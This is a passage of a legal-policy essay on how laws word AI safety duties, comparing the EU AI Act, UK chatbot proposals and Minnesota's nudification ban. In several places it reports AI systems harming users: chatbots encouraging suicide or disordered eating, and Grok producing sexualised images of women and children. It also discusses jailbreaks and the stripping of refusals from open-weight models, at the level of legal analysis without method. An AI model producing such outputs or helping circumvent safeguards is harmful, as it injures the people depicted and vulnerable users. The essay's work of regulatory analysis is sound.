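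Greenberg's objection applies to AI, though less strongly when a regulator can revise guidance under the statute. Copyright law mostly left such updating to judges, who have to wait for a lawsuit. Koops's suggestions for making neutral laws work include putting general and specific rules at different levels and giving some provisions an expiry date.

### How definitions age

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 with a definition of AI that it hoped would be as neutral and future-proof as possible. But the definition relied on a list of techniques, such as machine learning and statistical methods, and lawmakers replaced it before they passed the Act. The final version closely follows one that governments agreed at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It describes AI systems as inferring from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions,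 whatever technique they use. The proposal also ran into trouble because it sorted systems into risk levels by their intended use, such as marking exams or screening migrants, and ChatGPT, released in late 2022, had no particular intended use.

Lawmakers responded by adding separate rules for general-purpose models. All providers of these models must supply documentation, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also carry out adversarial testing and reduce risks, among other duties. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A computing cluster performing a billion billion operations per second would need about four months to do that many.

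France, Germany and Italy opposed this, saying the Act should regulate "the application of AI and not the technology as such". Industry groups also complained that the new rules weren't neutral. They were right, since the rules cover a particular kind of model and set a threshold based on how it was trained. But Ojanen concludes that the rules made the Act more durable, because without them it would have been badly out of date from the start. In this view, a specific rule should be judged by whether it widens or narrows the law's reach as technology changes.

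That seems right about the category of general-purpose models, but less right about the computation threshold. Meyers and colleagues warn that training computation may quickly become a poor proxy for risk. Through distillation, for example, developers can train a small model on the outputs of a large one and get much of its ability with a fraction of the computation. The threshold is an even worse proxy for some of the harms that a safety-by-design duty would address. An image generator can make convincing sexual pictures of a classmate even though it took far less computation to train than a leading chatbot. The drafters did, however, design the threshold to be replaceable. The Commission can change it without a new Act and can designate a model that falls below it, while a provider can argue that its model doesn't deserve the label. Industry had also wanted something specific and measurable,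 which "high-impact capabilities" is not.

The Online Safety Act became dated in a different place, its descriptions of the services it covers. These are mainly search engines and services through which users share material with each other. The Act describes them by function, as advocates of neutral drafting recommend, but its descriptions assume that harmful material comes from another user or from somewhere on the web. A chatbot that writes the material itself fits neither description.

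Suppose two companies offer the same model to the public, and one adds web search. The Act covers the chatbot with search but may not cover the other, though either could encourage a user to commit suicide. DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (December 2026), a British government announcement, acknowledges that "two chatbots that pose a similar risk can have different protections in place". Ofcom opened an investigation into X over the sexualised images made with Grok, but this gap prevented it from investigating the stand-alone Grok service in the same way.

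The Crime and Policing Act 2026 has since given the government a power to close the gap. The government is consulting until 26 January 2027 on which services to include and what to require of them. The candidates include image generators and tools that act on a user's behalf. The government plans to bring regulations to Parliament later in 2027. By then, the Online Safety Act will have been law for more than three years without its duties applying to providers of the chatbots it left out.

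Telecommunications law had a similar problem. A 2002 directive defined a communications service mainly by whether it conveyed signals, but internet calling services such as Skype did the same job for callers in a different way. Meyers and colleagues describe years of complaints that traditional telephone companies had duties their new competitors escaped. Courts also found the line hard to draw. In June 2019 the EU's Court of Justice held that the definition covered Skype's service for calling ordinary telephone numbers, and a week later that it did not cover Gmail. By then, lawmakers had already adopted a broader definition.

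In each case the drafters wanted a law that would outlast particular technologies, but they still assumed that AI tools have one purpose, that people write the harmful posts, or that whoever provides a call also carries it. Such assumptions are harder to spot in a draft than a brand name. One way to guard against them is to define a service by the harm it can do, as the Australian standards do for services that can generate specified kinds of material. This definition covers both chatbots, but it also covers a good deal of photo-editing software, so the regulator has to decide which risks are small enough to ignore.

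### Duties that only one technique can meet

A law can make a device compulsory without naming it. For example, if a law requires a sealed room to have fresh air, and only a ventilator can supply it, the law requires a ventilator.

The EU dropped a reference to a specific technology from its online copyright rules before adopting them. In 2016 the Commission proposed that large platforms should take measures "such as the use of effective content recognition technologies" to keep out copyrighted works. This meant upload filters, which compare each video or song with a database before it appears, and the proposal provoked large protests. Under Article 17 of the final law, the 2019 copyright directive, a platform is liable for its users' unauthorised uploads unless, among other things, it has made "best efforts" to ensure that specific works are unavailable once the owners have supplied the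 necessary information. The article also states that it must not lead to a general duty to monitor.

Poland asked the Court of Justice to annul the key parts of the article, arguing that they endangered freedom of expression. In April 2022, the court found that the article could still require filters in practice, even though the text no longer mentioned them. It reasoned that platforms receiving vast numbers of uploads have to check them in advance and that, depending on the number and type of uploads, only automatic tools can do this. At the hearing, neither the EU institutions nor the governments supporting them could name an alternative. The court still upheld the article, but only because it contained safeguards for lawful speech. It said a filter that can't adequately tell lawful uploads from unlawful ones would not be acceptable.

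The episode suggests testing any proposed duty by asking its drafters to name two different techniques that would satisfy it today. If they can name only one, they should openly debate that technique, including its errors and cost.

The marking code may already be an example in AI law. It requires metadata that carries a digital signature and reveals any tampering. IPTC (2026), a body that sets technical standards for the news industry, says that only C2PA, an open standard for recording where a file came from, meets these criteria, although the code never mentions it. If that is correct, a statute that named four qualities has led, through a code that named two layers, to one specification. This is partly because one of the qualities is "interoperable", which means that different companies' tools can work together, and that is easiest when they all use the same standard.

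A duty to prevent harmful outputs could have larger hidden requirements. Suppose again that a user uploads a photograph of a woman and asks for a version in a bikini. If the law requires the provider to refuse unless the woman has consented, the provider has to find out who she is. It could demand identification and compare it with the face in the photograph, or block every such edit. In practice, the law would leave the provider to choose between biometric checks and a much less useful product, even if legislators believed they had left the means open.

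A decent defence of hidden mandates is that they expire by themselves. If somebody invents a better way to keep pirated films off a platform, Article 17 already permits it, whereas a statute that named filters would need amending. The drawback is that lawmakers may never look at the matter again. Ojanen cites the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who has argued for technology-specific laws because they become outdated and parliaments then have to reconsider them. That is a good argument for surveillance powers, Ohm's subject, because an outdated power lapses or shrinks. It is less attractive for child protection, because an outdated duty leaves children unprotected until the legislature updates it.

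### Open-weight models and small companies

Neutral wording can also favour one business model over another. The clearest case is a duty to prevent certain outputs reliably. A company that publishes its model's weights gives up most of the controls that a company hosting its own model keeps. Both have the same duty, but only the host can be confident of meeting it. If the duty is strict enough, it in effect bans publishing the weights of capable models.

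That would be a serious loss. Researchers use open-weight models to study how AI works, small companies build on them cheaply, and people with confidential documents can run them without sending anything to a large corporation. The objection to a uniform duty is that lawmakers should openly weigh these benefits before giving them up.

One reply is that unequal burdens may reflect unequal risks. A rule that lorries must be able to stop within a certain distance is harder on heavy lorries, but nobody calls it unfair. Meyers and colleagues, who generally favour neutrality, accept that the law may treat a technology or business model differently for an objective reason, such as a higher level of risk. The fact that a provider can't withdraw a dangerous model is surely relevant. But regulators would need evidence about the difference in harm, and that evidence is mixed. A provider's control over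 a model reduces risk only if the provider uses it. Grok was a hosted service whose owner could have filtered every picture, but its users still made the images.

Another reply is to match each party's duties to what it controls. Teichmann (2026) defends this principle in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, arguing that some of the original provider's obligations become impractical once the weights are public, so the burden should shift to whoever deploys the model. This works when the deployer is a hospital or a bank, but works badly when it is a private individual, such as a teenager running the model at home. The AI Act's definition of a deployer leaves out people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so in that case the burden shifts to nobody, except through the criminal law after the picture has been made. The human rights group WITNESS (2026) asked for stronger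 requirements on open-weight models in a draft of the marking code.

A clause such as "as far as technically feasible" doesn't resolve the dispute, because the answer depends on whether feasibility is judged before or after the weights are published. If it is judged afterwards, the provider can no longer filter anything, so the clause excuses it and releasing the weights becomes a way out of the duty. If it is judged beforehand, filtering was feasible and the provider gave it up by choosing to publish, so the duty may forbid release. A statute that uses the phrase for harmful outputs should say which moment counts. It could, for instance, require the provider to screen its training data, test whether modest further training brings the harmful outputs back, and withhold the weights only if they come back easily and the harm is grave. This would treat open-weight models differently, but the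 statute would state the difference explicitly, so opponents could see it and argue with it.

Meyers and colleagues note that general wording may also be harder for small companies to apply. The problem is worse when the wording in effect requires an expensive technology. Google says it has invested more than $100 million in Content ID, the system that recognises copyrighted material on YouTube. The copyright directive allows for this by giving lighter duties to platforms that are less than three years old and have a turnover below €10 million. These platforms have to try to stop removed works from reappearing only if they have more than five million visitors a month.

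Such an exemption suits copyright, where the loss usually grows with the size of the audience, but it suits sexual images less well. A three-person company can run an app that undresses photographs of thousands of schoolgirls, so the European Union's new ban on AI systems that generate such images (*Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) would achieve little if it exempted small companies. Making the duty cheaper to meet seems better than weakening it. Companies that supply models or marking tools can also sign up to the marking code, so that a small provider can buy a working solution instead of developing one. But DLA Piper points out that the small provider remains responsible if the tool fails, and the provider may have no way to test it.

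## How have lawmakers worded the duty for one harm, AI-made sexual images of real people?

Two laws from 2026 word the duty very differently. Minnesota forbids companies to let users "nudify" a picture of a real person, with no exception for companies that have safeguards. The European Union bans AI systems made for this purpose, but it bans a general-purpose system only if such pictures are a foreseeable result and the safeguards are inadequate.

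The Grok scandal gave lawmakers a vivid example of this harm. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) traces the scandal to a picture-editing function that Grok gained in late December 2025. People used it to sexualise photographs of women and girls and shared the results directly on X, and investigations followed almost immediately. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports thousands of nude images, some of minors. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 of children. Its estimate also counts images of people in swimwear and underwear.

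The Minnesota bill predates the scandal by ten months. Legislators introduced it on 26 February 2025, according to the Minnesota House of Representatives' *H. F. No. 1606* (2026), and amended it in the spring of 2026. It took effect on 1 August. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* describes it as the first outright ban on the technology in any US state.

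In Europe, the timing is more consistent with a response to the scandal. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to simplify the AI Act contained no such ban. In March 2026, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added one and the European Parliament adopted a similar position, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

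### Which pictures the laws cover

The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* defines nudifying as altering or generating an image or video so that it shows an intimate part "not depicted in an original unaltered image". The result must be realistic enough that a reasonable person would believe the intimate part belongs to an identifiable individual. An individual counts as identifiable if they recognise themselves, if somebody else recognises them, or if their name appears beside the picture.

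The EU's wording is wider than Minnesota's in some respects. Article 5(1)(ba) of the AI Act covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person "engaged in sexually explicit activities". The EU ban therefore covers a fake sound recording of a colleague having sex, but Minnesota's does not. The EU text also clearly covers a picture made from a typed name. In Minnesota, a company could argue that there was no "original" image if the user typed an actress's name and uploaded nothing.

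The difference is larger for the bikini request. According to recital 12 of the European Union's amending regulation, the ban doesn't affect realistic, partially nude pictures that don't reveal intimate parts. (Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before a law's articles. Courts use them to interpret the articles but can't use them to override those articles.) A generator that puts a classmate in a bikini therefore doesn't break the EU ban, and neither does a shop's virtual fitting room. Many of the sexualised pictures made with Grok would also fall outside the ban, although data protection law or national rules on image rights may still apply to them.

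Minnesota takes its definition of "intimate part" from the state's sexual-assault law, which lists the groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast as well as the genital area. If AI altered a photograph of a woman in jeans to show her in a bikini, she could argue that the new image exposes an intimate part because it shows her inner thighs. A court might still doubt that legislators who chose the word "nudify" meant to include swimwear.

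In the EU, an AI-made nude picture of an adult is lawful if that person consents. The consent must be explicit and cover that particular use, so a woman who posts her holiday photographs has not agreed to a sexual version of them (Yokota, 2026, *What does the EU ban on nonconsensual sexual AI content cover?*). Labelling the picture as fictional does not replace consent. Minnesota's law has no exception for consent. Read literally, it forbids an app that shows a patient how she might look after breast surgery, even if she uploaded the photograph herself. A recital in the EU law explicitly allows medical simulations.

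For children, the EU has a separate ban in Article 5(1)(bb), and consent can't make the material lawful. The child need not be a real, identifiable person, whereas Minnesota's nudification law protects only identifiable individuals. The EU text makes an exception where national law recognises a right to handle the material, for example in criminal investigations. *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), by INHOPE, the international association of hotlines for reporting child abuse material, notes that the exception can also cover authorised testing of AI systems. This matters for guardrails because testers have to try to get past a filter to find out whether it works.

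### What a company must do in Minnesota

Anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service must not "allow a user to access, download, or use" it to nudify a picture, and must not nudify one on a user's behalf. Nobody may advertise such a service. The enacted text has no defence for a company that installed good safeguards, and it does not require the state to show intent or carelessness.

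This is an outcome-based standard that permits no failures. It is also about as technology-neutral as a law can be, since the legislature named no filter, training method or type of AI.

A company's best argument rests on the verb "allow". A provider with a strong filter could argue that it did not allow what a user did by getting past the filter. The argument is weaker against the other prohibition, on nudifying a picture "on behalf of a user", because that wording doesn't include "allow" and a hosted image generator makes the picture on the company's own computers.

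The legislature exempted ordinary editing software. The prohibitions don't apply when a service requires the user's "technical skill", which means a substantial use of individual technological or artistic skill and judgment in controlling the output. Painting a body by hand in a conventional photo editor takes such skill, so the editor's maker is exempt. If the maker adds a button that does the same job automatically, it loses the exemption. The law therefore covers more software as editing tools get easier to use, without any amendment.

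A provider would probably struggle to claim the exemption on the grounds that its system can only be misused through jailbreaks, which are requests written to get around a system's refusals. Devising a sequence of twelve innocent-looking requests takes some skill, but the exemption applies only if the service requires skill, and once someone posts the sequence online, the next user only has to copy it.

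The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The person in the picture can sue for up to three times her actual losses, plus punitive damages. The Minnesota House Research Department's *H.F. 1606*, a summary of an earlier version of the bill, shows that $500,000 was originally the minimum penalty. The change to a maximum matters for companies that try hard and fail, because a judge can now impose a small penalty. A company's safeguards may well influence the amount, though they don't affect whether it broke the law.

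### When the EU ban covers a general-purpose system

A provider may not put an AI system on the EU market if its intended purpose is to make the forbidden material. Under the AI Act, the intended purpose is the use the provider specifies, including in advertising and instructions. The ban clearly covers an app advertised as able to "undress anyone". It is harder to apply to an app sold as an outfit changer that in fact removes clothes altogether, but the authorities can use the test for systems with other purposes.

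Under that test, set out in Article 5(1a), an authority has to establish two things. The forbidden output must be "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical modification, and the system must lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent the output and correct misuse. A system with no safeguards therefore doesn't break the ban if it can't make realistic pictures of people, and neither does a capable one with adequate safeguards.

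Foreseeability depends on the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities and user-facing functions. Misuse is much easier to foresee with a social network button for editing strangers' photographs than with a program that draws floor plans. Since the Grok scandal, no provider of a general photo editor can plausibly claim that it never thought people might use it to make sexual images of real people.

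"Reproducible" presumably excludes freak results, but the regulation doesn't define it. If a generator fulfils one forbidden request in 20, at random, a user who tries 60 times has about a 95% chance of getting at least one picture, so anyone patient can reproduce the outcome. If it fulfils one request in 10,000, the same 60 attempts succeed only about 0.6% of the time, but ten million such requests would still produce about a thousand pictures. It is unclear whether an authority should consider one user's chances or the output of the whole service.

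The phrase "without requiring significant technical modification" means a provider doesn't have to guard against what its product can do only after someone else has significantly modified it. Rewording a request doesn't modify the product, so ordinary jailbreaks count against the provider if it could reasonably have foreseen them. Retraining a model on thousands of pornographic pictures probably is a significant modification. Small add-on files that change what an image model produces are harder to classify. Making one takes expertise, but thousands of other people can then download and install it in minutes. The file changes the model's output a lot with little effort from the user, and the regulation doesn't settle whether the effect or the effort determines what is significant. If effort counts, the provider's duty will expand as the tools improve, much as Minnesota's exemption will shrink.

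Recital 12 explains what "reasonable and adequate" safeguards are. They must be reasonable for the specific system, and they are adequate if they "align with" the state of the art and also "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the forbidden output. Because both conditions apply, a provider that copies its competitors' filter is still in breach if the filter doesn't work, so a careless industry can't set its own low standard. It is less clear how the recital treats a provider whose unusual safeguard works better than everyone else's. Punishing that provider for departing from common practice would be odd, so "align with" probably means "be at least as good as".

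The same recital lists measures that a provider "could" use:

- cleaning the training data
- training the model to refuse
- safe prompt design and controls on outputs
- guardrails that check prompts while the system is running
- classifying and filtering content
- restrictions on use
- detection of abuse
- a procedure for users to report material and have the provider act on it.

None of these is compulsory, and having all of them doesn't guarantee compliance. This is a clever way to give guidance without fixing the technology, because the duty in the article will stay the same even if half the list is obsolete in 2029.

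The article and the recital differ somewhat on how well the safeguards must work. The article requires them to "reliably prevent" the output, while the recital allows safeguards that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. Providers will prefer the recital because no filter is perfect, but the article's stricter wording is the binding one. A court could reconcile the two by treating a very low failure rate as reliable prevention, though neither text gives a figure.

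The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that people report. It has no deadline for doing so, whereas Baroness Kidron's proposal in Britain set one of 14 days. The provider's duties depend on how it released the system. A provider that runs its generator on its own website can be expected to monitor misuse, within the limits of privacy law. For an open-source release, the recital requires only corrective measures that are reasonable given that form of distribution. The provider could presumably release a safer version and warn people about the old one.

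A deployer breaks the EU ban only if it uses a system in order to make the forbidden material. Accidental output doesn't count, and a company may use a badly protected generator for other work, such as making brochures. The provider remains responsible for the missing safeguards.

The penalties also differ. The maximum EU fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A company with a turnover of €100 billion could have to pay €7 billion. A nudify app with a turnover of €2 million could have to pay at most €140,000, which is less than Minnesota can seek for a single picture. The small app is the more likely offender, and losing access to app stores and payment services may deter it more than the fine would.

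### Four systems under both laws

The table applies both laws to four invented systems. "Uncertain" marks results that the wording does not settle.

| System | Minnesota | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| An app made to undress people in photographs | Forbidden | Forbidden, unless the app reliably limits itself to people who have consented |
| A general image generator whose filter sometimes fails | Probably a violation at each failure. Uncertain: whether a company with a strong filter "allows" the use | Uncertain: depends on how easily users can repeat the failure and whether the filter is adequate |
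| An open-weight model that a third party has altered to make nude pictures | Third party: forbidden if it offers a version that needs no skill. Original publisher: uncertain | Third party: forbidden if it puts the altered system on the market for this purpose. Original publisher: uncertain |
| A chatbot that makes such pictures until the provider corrects it within a day | Probably a violation for each picture made before the correction | Probably lawful if the earlier safeguards were adequate. Unlawful if there were none and the failure was foreseeable and reproducible |

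The two laws treat an app dedicated to making these images in almost the same way. Under both, the quality of the app's filters is irrelevant, because the prohibited image is what customers pay for. In Minnesota, the app is illegal even if every customer uploads only a picture of themselves.

Suppose users of the general image generator make a million attempts a year to produce forbidden pictures, and the filter stops all but one in 10,000. The generator then produces a hundred forbidden pictures, for which the maximum penalty in Minnesota is $50 million. The provider can lower that figure with a better filter, but it can't be sure of reaching zero unless it stops editing pictures of people or stops serving Minnesota. Under the EU test, the provider would present its test results, compare its filter with the best ones available and show how it responded to reports. It might well win, but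 it can't be sure of that in advance.

A provider that wants to be safe under both laws would probably block every realistic nude edit of a photograph, without trying to identify who is in it. This avoids the consent problem and would have little effect on most users. It would not be enough if Minnesota's law does cover the inner thigh, because the provider would then also have to block edits that show people in swimwear.

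Open-weight models divide responsibility among several people. For example, a laboratory might publish an image model trained to refuse nudity, a hobbyist might remove the refusals and post the result, and a teenager might download it and make a nude image of a classmate. In Minnesota, the hobbyist is the easiest to pursue, if he still owns or controls the software and using it takes no special skill. The laboratory can say that its own version refused and that removing the refusals took technical skill, though its position is weaker if removing them took only two clicks. It might also dispute that it "controls" a copy on a stranger's computer, but the law applies to anyone who owns *or* controls the software.

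In the EU, the laboratory's liability depends on whether the hobbyist's change was significant. If the laboratory published only the weights, it may also argue that it has not put a system on the market, because Article 5 bans AI *systems*, and under the AI Act a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become one. But the Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't apply to prohibited practices, and recital 12 mentions open-source releases when it discusses corrections, so lawmakers evidently expected the ban to cover some of them. The teenager is probably not a "deployer", because he is a private user, so only other laws apply to him.

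In Minnesota, fixing the chatbot quickly limits the number of violations but doesn't excuse those that have already happened. If 200 people made a picture before the provider fixed the fault, the maximum penalty is $100 million, however fast the engineers worked. The attorney general could decide not to sue, or ask for much less.

The EU provider needs prevention as well as correction, because the article joins them with "and". A company that launches without any filter and waits for complaints has not complied, even if it answers each one within an hour. A company that tested its chatbot thoroughly, missed a new kind of jailbreak and corrected it quickly has a good case that it complied. But that jailbreak is "known" from then on, and if it works on the company's next model a month later, the company will find it much harder to argue that its safeguards are adequate.

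### What the critics wanted changed

AlgorithmWatch (2026), a research and campaign group in Berlin, supported an EU ban but opposed a blanket ban on systems whose safeguards people had overcome only with considerable effort. In April, while the institutions were still negotiating, it argued that only providers and deployers without adequate protective measures should be liable, because nobody can rule out jailbreaks completely. It wanted companies to make these measures as strict as possible and test them regularly.

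The final text largely follows this approach, but one difference could decide cases. AlgorithmWatch looked at the effort needed to defeat the safeguards, while the regulation refers to technical modification. A user might spend forty hours rewording requests before one works. AlgorithmWatch's wording would excuse the provider because of the effort involved. Under the regulation, the user has modified nothing, so the provider has to argue that nobody could reasonably have foreseen this jailbreak or that its safeguards were adequate anyway. This stricter treatment has some justification, because other users can copy the successful wording in seconds.

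AlgorithmWatch's *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence* adds that third parties who deliberately remove safeguards must bear the liability, and that the rules should not hinder open-source development. The regulation only partly meets this demand. Recital 12 confirms that the ban covers a deployer who circumvents safeguards to make the forbidden material. But a safeguard that anyone can remove without significant modification may never have been adequate, so the recital doesn't release the original publisher every time someone else removes a safeguard.

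The ban also leaves open how much protection is sufficient. Michael McNamara, who helped to lead the European Parliament's work on the amendment, said there had been "a big lack of legal certainty until now" (Euronews, 2026). The ban does make it certain that providers have a duty, which was doubtful when EU law treated these pictures mainly as a matter of privacy and illegal content. But a provider still can't tell what failure rate would put it in breach. Article 5 does not require providers to submit anything before launch, so Euronews overstates the duty when it reports that all providers "must prove" their systems meet the standard. Still, the recital's word "demonstrably" means that a provider without test results will be in a weak position if an authority asks for them.

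Proof of consent is the most difficult issue for services that deliberately make sexual pictures of real adults. Under Recital 12, such a service should have means of reliably collecting and demonstrating the consent of the person depicted, in line with data protection law. A tick-box saying "I have her permission" is hardly reliable, because the user ticking it has a reason to lie. The service could instead ask the person depicted for a live picture of their face, compare it with the uploaded photograph and record their agreement to that particular image. But it would then hold a collection of faces, names and sexual pictures that blackmailers would want to steal. The check could also fail if somebody pressured the person into agreeing, since consent must be freely given. The regulation sets the result and leaves the service to find a method, and it isn't obvious that a good one exists.

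The Commission may soon fill some of these gaps. On 2 December, the day the ban took effect, it opened a consultation on draft guidelines for both prohibitions, which will supplement its existing guidelines on banned AI practices. The consultation runs until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), a report in the Swedish technology press. Companies had to comply before the guidance was final. Providers of general-purpose systems would benefit most from worked examples of a reproducible failure, a significant modification and a correction that came too late.

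## How much prevention should the duty demand?

Minnesota's nudification law allows companies no failures, while the EU's ban allows some if the safeguards are adequate. For other harms, lawmakers have tried several different approaches, including laws that require little more than a published plan.

Suppose a companion chatbot, an app that acts as a friend or partner, encourages a 15-year-old girl to skip meals after six weeks of daily conversation. The company tested the chatbot carefully before launch, but only in short conversations. The table lists the possible wordings of the duty from strictest to loosest and applies each to this case. SB 1047 and the framework laws deal only with catastrophes, so the last column applies their wording to a smaller harm than they cover.

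| What the duty demands | Real text | What became of it | Has the company broken it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harmful output | Amendments 360 and 368 to the UK's Crime and Policing Bill | The Lords passed them in March 2026 and the Commons rejected them in April | Yes |
| A product "not foreseeably capable" of harmful output | California's AB 1064 | The governor vetoed it in October 2025 | Yes, if it could have foreseen this kind of reply |
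| Reasonable care | California's SB 1047 | The governor vetoed it in September 2024 | Only if a careful company would have tested long conversations |
| Proportionate measures | The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 | In force, but not yet for every chatbot | Only if such tests were proportionate to the risk and to the company's size |
| A published safety framework, and adherence to it | California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 | California's is in force; the others take effect on 1 January 2027 | Only if it had promised such tests |

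### Britain's chatbot offences

Under Amendment 360, printed in full in Hansard, it is an offence to create or supply a chatbot that produces language promoting terrorism or real-world violence, or content that threatens national security. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Amendment 368 covers all illegal content. For users under 18, it also covers legal content that is harmful to children and designs that encourage them to stay longer. Both amendments also make it an offence to supply a chatbot without assessing these risks, or to fail to manage them.

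Under a literal reading of Amendment 360, one bad output is enough for a company to commit the first offence, however careful it was. A court might have read the offence less strictly, because English judges presume that a serious crime requires a guilty mind unless Parliament clearly says otherwise. Companies would not have known which reading was right until the first prosecution. The drafting also needed work, since one clause requires makers of companion chatbots to ensure that the chatbot suggests the relationship should exclude all others, surely the opposite of what the drafters meant.

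The amendments came from Baroness Kidron, who had proposed compulsory risk assessments for image models two weeks earlier. In her speech of 18 March, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, she argued that dangerous products were already on the market. She described the death of Sewell Setzer, an American boy. His mother had told members of both Houses that month how a Character.AI chatbot encouraged his suicide. Kidron also cited tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, in which eight of ten chatbots would help plan attacks such as a school shooting. She said parents had nowhere to turn because Ofcom has no duty to deal with individual complaints and the police have no perpetrator to pursue.

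Kidron also thought civil fines were too weak a threat. She told the House that the Online Safety Act had so far produced only one fine, of £55,000. Ofcom had also fined the pornography company AVS Group £1 million the previous December, but even that is a small sum for a large AI company.

The government wanted ministers to have the power to extend the Online Safety Act by regulations. Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister, objected that the offences Kidron proposed required neither intent nor knowledge and would apply only to companies based in Britain, as Danielle de Wolfe reported in *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots that promote terrorism*. He said the power had to be broad because "no stable technological line" separates one category of chatbot from another. Kidron replied that a broad power guaranteed nothing. It didn't define a chatbot, and officials had told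 her privately that they expected to narrow its scope later.

Lord Davies, for the Conservatives, disliked both proposals. In the same debate, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, he asked who would face prison under Kidron's offences: the engineer, the employee who pressed the "publish" button, the chief executive, the investors, or perhaps Apple for listing the app. He also found it shocking that a minister could rewrite an Act of Parliament by regulation, and warned that a later government might use the power to abolish rules on AI. The enacted wording makes that difficult, because any regulations must have the purpose of reducing harm.

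The Lords backed Kidron by 203 votes to 148. They then passed the government's power by 83 to 64, so the bill returned to the Commons with both.

On 14 April the Commons removed the offences. The minister, Sarah Jones, argued that regulation would be more effective and proportionate than criminal law, mainly because it could apply to companies abroad. According to Parallel Parliament, she also claimed that Kidron's amendments would miss image generators and talking toys. She was right about image generators, since the amendments define a chatbot by its humanlike conversation, but a toy that chats with a child seems to fit that definition. Dame Caroline Dinenage, a Conservative MP, said that aircraft designers don't wait for a crash before they consider safety. She complained that the government was still thinking about taking content down when companies should prevent the harm.

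Two days later Kidron asked the Lords to insist on the offences and lost by 115 votes to 121 (Hansard). By then the government had offered to report to Parliament on its progress by the end of the year. Kidron called this "process, not action" (Parallel Parliament). The bill became law on 29 April.

Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers impose, by regulation, the Online Safety Act's duties about illegal content, or similar duties, on any internet service that can generate AI content. The duties can apply to foreign services and can cover a service's design as well as its operation, which answers part of Dinenage's complaint. Both Houses must approve the regulations but can't amend them. A chatbot that runs entirely on the user's own computer is presumably not an internet service, though Kidron's proposed offence of supplying a chatbot would have covered it.

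Apart from that gap, the power covers more kinds of product than the offences did, but fewer kinds of harm. The law firm Stephenson Harwood, in *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026), points out that the power concerns only illegal conduct. Amendment 368 would also have covered encouraging a girl to skip meals, which may well not be a crime. In the same month, Parliament passed a separate Act for such harms. It allows ministers to restrict children's access to online services or particular features, which keeps children away from a chatbot without making it safer.

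Even "illegal" is hard to apply to a machine. A person who encourages a suicide commits a crime only if they intend to encourage it, and a chatbot legally has no intentions. Lord Clement-Jones therefore wanted the government to promise that its regulations would drop the need to prove human intent. The Act allows ministers to do this by changing the Online Safety Act's provisions on bots, but they are not obliged to.

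The consultation that opened on 8 December 2026 asks how to close the gap, rather than whether to, according to Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026). The government proposes a new category of AI services under Ofcom's supervision. Providers would have to assess how likely their service is to generate illegal material and reduce that likelihood. DCMS gives the maximum fine as £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Kidron's complaint about speed has held up well, since ministers presented the power in April as the quick and effective route but were still asking in December how to use it.

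The government had the better argument about strictness, at least for the offence of supplying a chatbot that produces forbidden content. Because the outputs are partly random, a company could do everything possible to prevent such content and still commit the crime. But this argument doesn't apply to the offences of failing to assess risks and failing to manage them, which a careful company can avoid. Parliament could have kept those two and dropped the first. Foreign companies would still have been hard to prosecute, which is a good reason to give Ofcom powers as well.

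### "Not foreseeably capable"

California's AB 1064 would have excused unforeseeable failures. It would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to a child unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of behaviour including sexually explicit interactions, encouraging self-harm or violence (California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025)), and encouraging drug use or disordered eating (BillTrack50's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025)). In September 2025, before passing the bill, legislators removed its whistleblower protections, its limits on training with children's data and its application to AI products other than companion chatbots, according to the California Legislature's analysis for the Senate.

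How much the duty demands depends on the word "foreseeably", which could be read in two ways. On a broad reading, no company could comply, because anyone can foresee that a chatbot built on a language model will eventually say something terrible to somebody. On a narrower reading, the company must rule out only the failures that proper testing would reveal. The maker of the girl's chatbot would then probably be in breach, because it never tested weeks of daily conversation, which is the normal use of a companion app.

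AB 1064 was stricter than the British offences in one respect. It covered what a chatbot was capable of doing, so it applied before anything had gone wrong.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 13 October 2025. He supported its aim but wrote that such broad restrictions might unintentionally ban minors from using these products altogether. He signed a milder bill, SB 243, which requires companies to have protocols for responding to suicidal users, remind minors that they are talking to AI, and prevent sexually explicit material (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026)). The Assembly struck AB 1064 from its file in January 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025).

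Companies sometimes leave a market rather than accept the risk. Character.AI closed its chatbot to under-18s after Setzer's death, when it faced lawsuits and public anger but no law like AB 1064. In the early 1980s, American parents sued manufacturers over injuries they attributed to the whooping-cough vaccine. Two of the three domestic makers of the combined vaccine that contained it withdrew, and the third estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales. Those makers faced ordinary liability law, which demands much less than perfection.

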